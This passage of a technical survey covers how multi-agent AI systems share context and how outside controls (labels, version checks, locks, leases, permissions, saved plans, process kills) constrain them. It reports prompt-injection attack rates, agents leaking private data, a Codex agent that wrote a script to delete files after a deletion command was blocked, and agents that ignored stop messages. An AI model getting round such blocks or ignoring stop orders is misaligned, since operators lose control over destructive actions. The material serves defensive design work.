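With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, PRUDENTIA completed 73.2 per cent of tasks and needed 19.2 approvals, while FIDES completed 75.7 per cent and needed 36.8. The approvals were counted as if a person made the right decision every time. Kolluri and colleagues point out that people who face constant requests start approving them without reading, which is a good reason to keep requests few.

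*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FLOWSEAL, a newer system designed to stop an agent from giving a person's private data to someone who asks for it. FLOWSEAL labels each sensitive record with its owner and checks every attempt to write or share. A separate model call, which does not see the conversation, compares the outgoing text with the protected records. In tests, between 0 and 3.3 per cent of protected items leaked. The agent completed 72.4 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9 per cent for the best alternative. AgentLeak's filter on internal messages also lowered task completion by a few percentage points, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

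It is less clear how much protection labels add for recent models. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that every model in its test resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks even with the label rules switched off. Older models did much worse on another benchmark, WASP. An unprotected agent running o4-mini was diverted from its task in 25 per cent of attacks on a copy of GitLab and 52.8 per cent on a copy of Reddit, while PRUDENTIA blocked all the attacks. The best argument for labels today is that they do not rely on the model to recognise new attacks.

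A label also doesn't show whether a statement is true. In the timeout task, an agent still using the old maximum from limits.md, a trusted file, has the wrong number in its trusted context.

### Private contexts, scoped stores and full sharing

An organisation with several agents has to decide how much they share by default.

| Arrangement | What each agent can read | Main risk to privacy | Main risk from bad text |
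|---|---|---|---|
| Private contexts | Its own context and the messages it receives | An agent puts too much in a message | Spreads only through messages |
| Scoped shared store | Entries that its role permits | Someone sets the permissions too widely | Reaches every agent permitted to read the entry |
| Full sharing | Everything | Every agent holds every secret | Reaches every agent at once |

Full sharing is common because it takes no effort to set up. El Yagoubi and colleagues report that in MetaGPT, a framework for software projects, every agent could see every role's messages, and that in AutoGPT any step could read any stored data. In their median scenario, an agent that received everything would get 26 sensitive fields it didn't need. Full sharing is suitable when every agent is allowed to see all the material and the material comes from trusted sources, such as when several agents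 work on one public code library.

Giving each agent a private context reduces leaks only if the agents write careful messages, and the agents in AgentLeak did not. Private contexts also bring back the failures seen in HiddenBench, where agents never mentioned the right facts.

In a scoped shared store, each entry carries its own conditions. For the medical leave, the HR agent might write:

| Field | Entry |
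|---|---|
| Fact | The employee is away from 2 to 20 November |
| Readers | HR, manager, payroll |
| Purpose | Arranging cover and pay |
| Source | Leave approval, read on 12 October at 09:15 |
| Trust | Trusted |
| Who may change it | HR |
| Delete after | 30 November |

The certificate would be a separate entry that only HR could read. The manager's agent then gets the dates without relying on the HR agent to keep the certificate private in conversation. The source and time let any agent check whether the entry is out of date, and the limit on who may change it stops an agent that has read a hostile page from rewriting it for everyone.

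The store has to enforce these conditions in software, because an agent that reads "for HR only" may ignore it. Even then, the HR agent can open the certificate and describe it in a message to the manager's agent. The label therefore has to stay with the text in the HR agent's context and carry over to any message the agent writes about it. Deleting an entry from the store also leaves copies with agents that have already read it, until the harness removes them.

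Someone must also decide before the work begins who needs what information, and a lead agent often can't foresee that. A sensible default is to let an agent see that a restricted entry exists and ask for it, as long as the entry's title reveals nothing confidential. For example, the manager's agent can safely see the title "Certificate received" but not "Oncology referral".

### What the two protocols leave open

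Many agents now exchange information through two open standards. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect an agent's harness to outside tools and data, and Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in 2025 to connect agents to each other. The table follows their 2025 specifications.

| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| What it carries | Descriptions of tools, tool calls and their results, files and other data, ready-made prompts | A card that describes an agent's skills and how to log in, messages, the status of tasks, finished outputs |
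| What stays private by design | The full conversation, which remains with the application running the agent | Each agent's memory, plans and tools |
| What the developer must decide | What goes into each call, when to ask the user, whether to trust the result | What goes into each message, what the other agent may access, whether to trust its reply |

Both designs start with private contexts and pass selected pieces between them, but neither determines whether a particular recipient should get a particular fact. MCP's specification sets out principles of consent and privacy but says that the protocol cannot enforce them. If the assistant books the employee's absence through a calendar tool, the protocol will transmit a diagnosis in the "description" field just as it transmits the dates. In a smaller AgentLeak test, agents put unneeded sensitive data into tool calls in 62 to 86 per cent of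 scenarios, depending on the model.

Developers can add the missing control around the protocol. Shim and colleagues ran FLOWSEAL with an agent that used live Gmail and Notion through MCP, and FLOWSEAL checked each outgoing call before it reached the service. A2A messages need a similar check on the sending side, because the sender can't enforce its labels once another organisation's agent has the text.

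### What people may see of an agent's context, and the reverse

The exact request shows an operator what an agent can see, but it may contain things the operator has no right to read. A technician who looks after the medical-leave assistant needs to know why it failed to book the clinic, but not the employee's diagnosis. The harness could show the technician the sequence of tool calls, the labels and the refused email's address, with the personnel file blanked out. It could also let them check specific facts, such as whether the rule about outside emails was in the context, by searching the text without displaying it. If the cause is in the file itself, the HR officer has to read the file to find it.

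People other than the operator may see a context by accident. *Impossible to hide secret* (2026) collected users' complaints about AI coding tools, and 8.8 per cent of the privacy problems involved information crossing into the wrong session, project or account. One person reported seeing messages from a stranger's session in Claude Desktop. Another reported that Claude Code kept their complete conversation history as plain text on their computer, where anyone with access to the account could read it. The users may be mistaken about the causes of these problems.

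The employee also has a claim to see the context, because it describes them. People interviewed by Zhang and colleagues wanted to review, edit, delete and sort what an assistant remembered about them, and to control what it inferred. Without that control, some disguised what they typed or withheld details. An employee who does this may leave out a fact the assistant needs, such as a date when they cannot travel, and the operator will not be able to tell that it is missing.

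Agents also often see more private information than they should. In *AgentPrivArena*, without any safeguards, 79.2 per cent of the sensitive items reached the agent's context, and the agent disclosed at least one in 46.8 per cent of tasks. An assistant with access to the employee's whole mailbox also reads messages from people who never agreed to let an agent read them. Giving it only the messages from the clinic would protect those people and keep hostile text in the rest of the mailbox away from the assistant.

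However, a model that reads fewer sensitive items does not necessarily leak less. Gemini 2.5 Flash read the smallest share of sensitive items, 62.4 per cent, but other models leaked less. It may have read fewer because it searched badly. The assistant arranging the leave has to read the certificate to do its job, so limiting its access can reduce what it might reveal but can't replace checking what it sends.

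## Checks that do not depend on the agent's context

The software that holds a file, database or mailbox can refuse a request regardless of what is in the agent's context, because it checks the request against its own rules and its own record of the current state. If compaction has removed the payments rule, the agent may try to edit the payments service, but a server that requires the operator's approval for such an edit will still refuse it. Re-inserting the rule after compaction, or correcting outdated text as Concord does, only makes the model more likely to act correctly.

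### Conditional writes

In a conditional write, the request names the version it is meant to replace. Suppose two agents are editing one shared settings file.

| Step | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents A and B both read version 7 | Both have "timeout 30, retries 3" |
| 2 | A saves "timeout 60, retries 3" to replace version 7 | The server accepts it as version 8 |
| 3 | B saves "timeout 30, retries 5" to replace version 7 | The server refuses, because the file is at version 8 |
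| 4 | B reads version 8 and saves "timeout 60, retries 5" to replace it | The server accepts it as version 9 |

Without the condition, B's save at step 3 would have put the timeout back to 30, and neither agent would have received an error. The server must compare the versions and save the file in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two writes that both name version 7 could pass the comparison before the server has saved either. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) tested this kind of check with simultaneous requests. In all 200 runs where the underlying state changed first, the software sent the work back instead of committing it.

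The harness should attach the version number that came with the text the agent read. If the model supplies the number itself, it could look up the latest one and send it with old text.

This check protects only the file being written. If an agent reads "60" in limits.md and a colleague then lowers the maximum to 45, the agent can still write 60 to config.yaml, because nobody else has changed config.yaml. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, present a system called STORM that also checks the files an agent has only read. If S is the list of files the agent has read, each with the version it saw, STORM accepts a write only if

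v_seen(g) = v_current(g) for every file g in S.

After a refusal, STORM returns the current text of the target file, the changes to it and a list of the other files that have changed. It also briefly reserves the target file for the refused agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) has the server record what each agent reads by logging every request for a document. The method extends a feature web servers have had since 1999, which lets a request name the version it expects. In a test where agents planned data systems, 590 of 639 saves rested on outdated versions without the check, and none of 638 did with it. But the log can miss text that an agent obtained earlier or elsewhere. In another test, the log for a single step missed 73.9 per cent of the material the agents drew on. Keeping the log for a whole session helped, though Khan still puts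 coverage of the reads that mattered below 70 per cent.

### The gap between checking and acting

An agent may check a condition in one step and act on it in a later one, and the condition may change in between. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It matters more for agents than for ordinary programs because a model may take seconds or minutes to choose the next action.

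Suppose other people change a resource six times an hour on average, at random moments. The chance of at least one change during a gap of d hours is then

1 − e^(−6d).

The chance is less than 0.01 per cent for a program that acts 50 milliseconds after checking, about 5 per cent for an agent that takes 30 seconds, and 63 per cent for one that works for ten minutes from what it read.

The state an agent has checked can change before the agent acts on it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a benchmark of 66 tasks to study this problem. They rewrote prompts, monitored the state for changes, and combined pairs of tools so that a single call both checked and acted. Together, these measures reduced the share of runs with this vulnerability only from 12 to 8 per cent. Browser agents can have the same problem, because a page can change after an agent has planned its next click.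 *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes work that found it in ten open-source browser agents.

### Transactions

A transaction groups steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. A database can, for example, check that the last hotel room is free and reserve it in one transaction, so that no other agent can take it between the check and the reservation.

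Transactions are harder when the steps involve several companies. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, software can cancel the hotel, but it can't unsend the email. The Atomix system therefore holds the email until the other steps have settled. In 500 trials where the email should not have gone out, Atomix never sent it, while a method that only undoes earlier steps sent it 400 times. When the email was deliberately mislabelled, Atomix sent it 300 times, so the protection depends on a developer correctly marking which actions are irreversible.

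### Locks and leases

A lock reserves a resource for one agent, which must hold the lock from its first read until its write. Mohammadi and colleagues had four simulated agents make conflicting changes to the same orders, such as cancelling an order and changing its delivery address. Locks that lasted for only a single tool call did almost nothing to prevent conflicts.

| Method | Conflicting changes per run | Average wait |
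|---|---:|---:|
| No control | 4.97 | 0 ms |
| Lock held for one tool call | 4.91 | 0 ms |
| Lock held for the whole task | 0 | 112 ms |
| Version check before saving | 0 | 0 ms |

The single-call lock protected the read and the write separately, so another agent could change the order while the first was planning. The whole-task lock prevented this but made agents wait an average of 45 milliseconds when they were working on different orders. The version check did not make agents wait because it rejected outdated changes, which the agents then had to redo.

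Long waits are common with real agents. The coding company Cursor first had its agents coordinate through a shared file with a lock. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it or changed the file without it, and that twenty agents slowed to the speed of two or three. Cursor says elsewhere that more prompting did not help. Version checks were simpler and more robust, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks. Cursor got better results by having some agents plan the work and others carry out separate tasks.

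A lease is a lock that expires, so an agent that crashes or forgets can't block the others indefinitely. An agent may still act as if it holds a lease that has run out, so the server can number the leases and refuse any write that carries an old number. Suppose agent A receives lease 41 at 10:00 for five minutes, but its model takes until 10:07 to answer. Agent B receives lease 42 at 10:05. When A tries to save at 10:07, the server refuses because 41 is no longer the current lease. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* reports a related test of time-limited permissions. The permission expired before the work finished in 199 of 200 runs, and the agent could not use it again without a new check in any of those 199.

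### When every write looks valid

Checking each write separately can miss an error that arises from the order of several agents' actions. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured such a case on a live cluster, a group of machines that run an organisation's services. Agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty software image, while Agent B had to create a trial copy of one of those services.

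Agent A listed the faulty services before the trial copy existed. Agent B then created the copy from the faulty image, and A repaired the services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the faulty image. A version check on that image would have allowed the write, because the image B had read was still current when B created the copy.

The researchers ran the same pair of tasks under several methods.

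| Method | What happened | Time | Final state |
|---|---|---:|---|
| One agent after the other | No conflict | 50.2 s | Correct |
| No coordination | The copy kept the faulty image | 31.8 s | Wrong |
| Locks | Each agent waited for the other until the software restarted B | 53.1 s | Correct |
| Check at the end | B had to redo all its work | 63.7 s | Correct |
| Notification and repair | B learned of the change and corrected one setting | 32.8 s | Correct |

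In CoAgent's own method, notification and repair, the software tells an agent when another agent has changed something the first one read, and the first agent decides what to redo. Over ten pairs of tasks with ten runs each, agents using this method worked 1.4 times as fast as agents working one after the other and used 15 per cent more tokens. Uncoordinated agents reached a correct state in 13 per cent of runs. Locks saved almost no time, and checking at the end was slower than working one after the other and used 83 per cent more tokens.

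CoAgent was correct about 5 per cent less often than agents working in turn, because the notified agent sometimes wrongly judged that a change didn't affect its task. That judgement depends on the model, whereas refusing a write does not. Lyu and colleagues built the second task in each pair to conflict with the first, so the results don't show how often agents conflict in ordinary work.

### Separate working copies

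Many coding tools keep agents from interfering with each other by giving each one its own copy of the project, often a git worktree, and combining the changes later. An agent can then run its tests without another agent's half-finished edits breaking them, and the operator can discard a failed attempt. But the agents don't see each other's changes, so conflicts remain hidden until someone merges the work.

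Some conflicts are visible when changes are merged because two agents have changed the same lines. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, replayed merges between 716 pairs of proposed changes that were open in the same project at the same time. Git reported a conflict in 19.8 per cent of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7 per cent of pairs from different products. About 42 per cent of the conflicts concerned whole files, for example when one agent had deleted a file that another had edited.

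Other conflicts merge without warning. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of an agent that speeds up a shop by caching recently used prices. Another agent adds a way to update many prices at once, which writes to the database but not to the cache. Each change works alone, and git merges them cleanly, but the shop then shows a price of 100 when the price in the database is 80.

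Xia and colleagues found only one failure of this kind in 834 runs on pairs of tasks taken from reviewed changes to Django, a web framework. When they deliberately had one task change functions that the other relied on, 105 of 108 runs failed. Review may have removed conflicts from the real changes, and the constructed changes were designed to fail, so neither result shows how often this failure occurs in unreviewed parallel work. A message describing the other agent's finished change prevented the failure in 89 of 108 runs, but agents working at the same time often have no finished change to describe.

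Giving agents separate copies works better than telling them to stay out of each other's way. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026), agents with separate copies scored 63.3 per cent on reproducing research code, compared with 55.5 per cent for agents that shared a folder and had only instructions to keep them apart. STORM adds enforced version checks to a shared folder. Its developers compared the arrangements on 16 programming libraries whose functions the agents had to write, measuring the average share of tests passed per library.

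| Model | One agent | Team with separate copies | Team using STORM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

STORM beat separate copies with every model, but a single agent did slightly better than STORM with two of the three models. STORM passed more tests in total with all three, mostly because it did better on large libraries. The teams could also make many more model calls than the single agent. These results support checking versions once an operator has decided to use a team, but they are weaker evidence for using a team at all.

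### Limiting what an agent can do

Version checks prevent writes based on outdated data, and permissions prevent actions the agent should never take. Both work regardless of what the model does, provided every route to the resource goes through them.

| Control | Use in the timeout task | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rule enforced by the tool | The deployment tool refuses changes to payments without a recorded approval | The agent changes the file with another tool |
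| Narrow credential | The agent's login can edit the other 29 services and nothing else | The agent writes a wrong value in one of the 29 |
| Deletion protection | The database can't be deleted until someone turns the protection off | The agent's login can also turn it off |
| Independent backup | A copy is kept in an account the agent can't reach | Changes since the last backup are lost |

Blocking particular commands is weaker than limiting access. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, the owner of DataTalks.Club recalls a post about a Codex agent that was blocked from using a deletion command, so it wrote a Python script to delete the files. The story is second-hand, but a filter for one command does not stop other programs from having the same effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also raises the question of what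 "deny" means when an agent can find another way. If the operator meant to prevent the result and not just the command, the agent's credentials should not allow that result.

### Approving an exact plan

If an operator approves "remove the duplicates", the agent still decides what is a duplicate. A saved plan gives the operator a fixed list of changes to approve, which the tool then carries out without asking the model to write it again. Terraform works this way if the operator saves the output of "plan" to a file and later applies that file. It rejects the saved plan if its state file has changed since the plan was saved.

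More generally, a tool can store a fingerprint h of the plan that the operator approved, along with the versions of the sources it relied on. It should carry out a plan only if

fingerprint(plan) = h, and every source still has the version recorded in the plan.

Applying only a saved, approved plan prevents the agent from changing the plan after approval and stops the tool from applying it to a different state. It doesn't prevent a mistaken approval. In the DataTalks.Club incident, the owner approved "destroy" without knowing that the state file had been replaced. A saved plan would have listed the live database for deletion, but he would still have had to read the list and recognise the name.

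An approver's information can also be out of date even when the plan is accurate. Suppose the operator approves a plan to set eight timeouts to 60, unaware that a colleague has lowered the maximum to 45. Reading the plan more carefully won't reveal the problem, because the plan describes exactly what will happen. The approval request should include the current contents of limits.md, and the tool should check that file again before it makes the changes. For a deletion, the request could show when someone last used the database and how many records it contains. An approval should also expire, because the facts behind it may change.

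### Whether people read approval requests

Asking for approval more often does not necessarily make an agent safer, because people may approve without reading or turn the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to run without approval. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to make a real decision. Some reports involved both problems. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code the script contains run.

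These reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they can't show what share of approvals people give without reading. Logs of approvals are also hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to keep working rather than growing trust in the agent.

Operators can reduce approval requests by allowing easily reversible actions within narrow permissions. In the timeout task, this would leave one request, for the payments service, instead of 30. Approving a whole plan also replaces many requests with one. But according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most products still request approval for individual commands and show little more than the command. The paper found claims of both low fatigue and high security only for methods that adjust the number of requests to the risk,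 and it found none of these methods in a commercial product.

Codex and Copilot CLI let operators approve an action once or grant permission for a whole session. Session-wide permission saves time but covers actions the operator has not yet seen. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. Session-wide permission is therefore better suited to running tests than to deleting data.

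### Stopping an agent from outside

A stop message typed into the chat is just more context, so it works only if the harness passes it to the model and the model follows it. Ending the agent's process or revoking its credentials does not require the model to read or obey anything. In the OpenClaw inbox incident, stop messages failed, and ending the agent's processes then worked.

| Method | When it takes effect | What may continue |
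|---|---|---|
| Stop message | When the model receives the message and follows it | The current command, and any later ones if the model ignores the message |
| Ending the process | Immediately on that computer | Jobs already running elsewhere, including subagents on other machines |
| Revoking credentials | When the service next checks them | Work on local files, and access through other credentials |

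An operator may need to both end an agent's process and revoke its credentials, because the two methods cover different cases. Ending the process is the quickest way to protect local files. Revoking credentials works even if the operator can't find the machine the agent is running on, but some services accept an existing login until it expires. Giving each agent its own credentials also helps, because revoking a shared login would stop every agent that uses it.

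An abrupt stop can leave work half finished. A transaction lets the database undo an incomplete group of changes, and a lease eventually expires, which frees anything the agent had reserved. If the agent was changing 30 separate files without either, someone has to find out which ones it had finished before the work can restart.

### Permitted actions that are still wrong

A version check can preserve incompatible ideas. Khan had several agents write parts of one shared text. When the server checked versions, it kept every agent's contribution, and all the final texts contained contradictions, compared with 85.6 per cent when later writes replaced earlier ones.

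Permission checks can also miss the combined effect of several actions. An agent may be allowed to copy a customer list into a report and to publish reports, but not to publish the customer list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that an approver who reviews each action separately can't see this problem, and that someone with a full log can see it only if they are willing to reconstruct what happened. It recommends showing the approver the combined effect together with the exact action that would complete it.

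Checks on versions and permissions won't catch an agent that acts on a false belief while staying within its authority. Suppose the team agrees in a meeting that the search service needs a timeout of 20, but nobody writes this down. An agent sets it to 45, the maximum in limits.md. It has read the latest files, it has permission to edit the service, and the operator has approved the exact change. The server accepts the edit because it has no way to tell that 45 is wrong. If someone had recorded the limit of 20 as a rule for that service, the server could have refused the edit.
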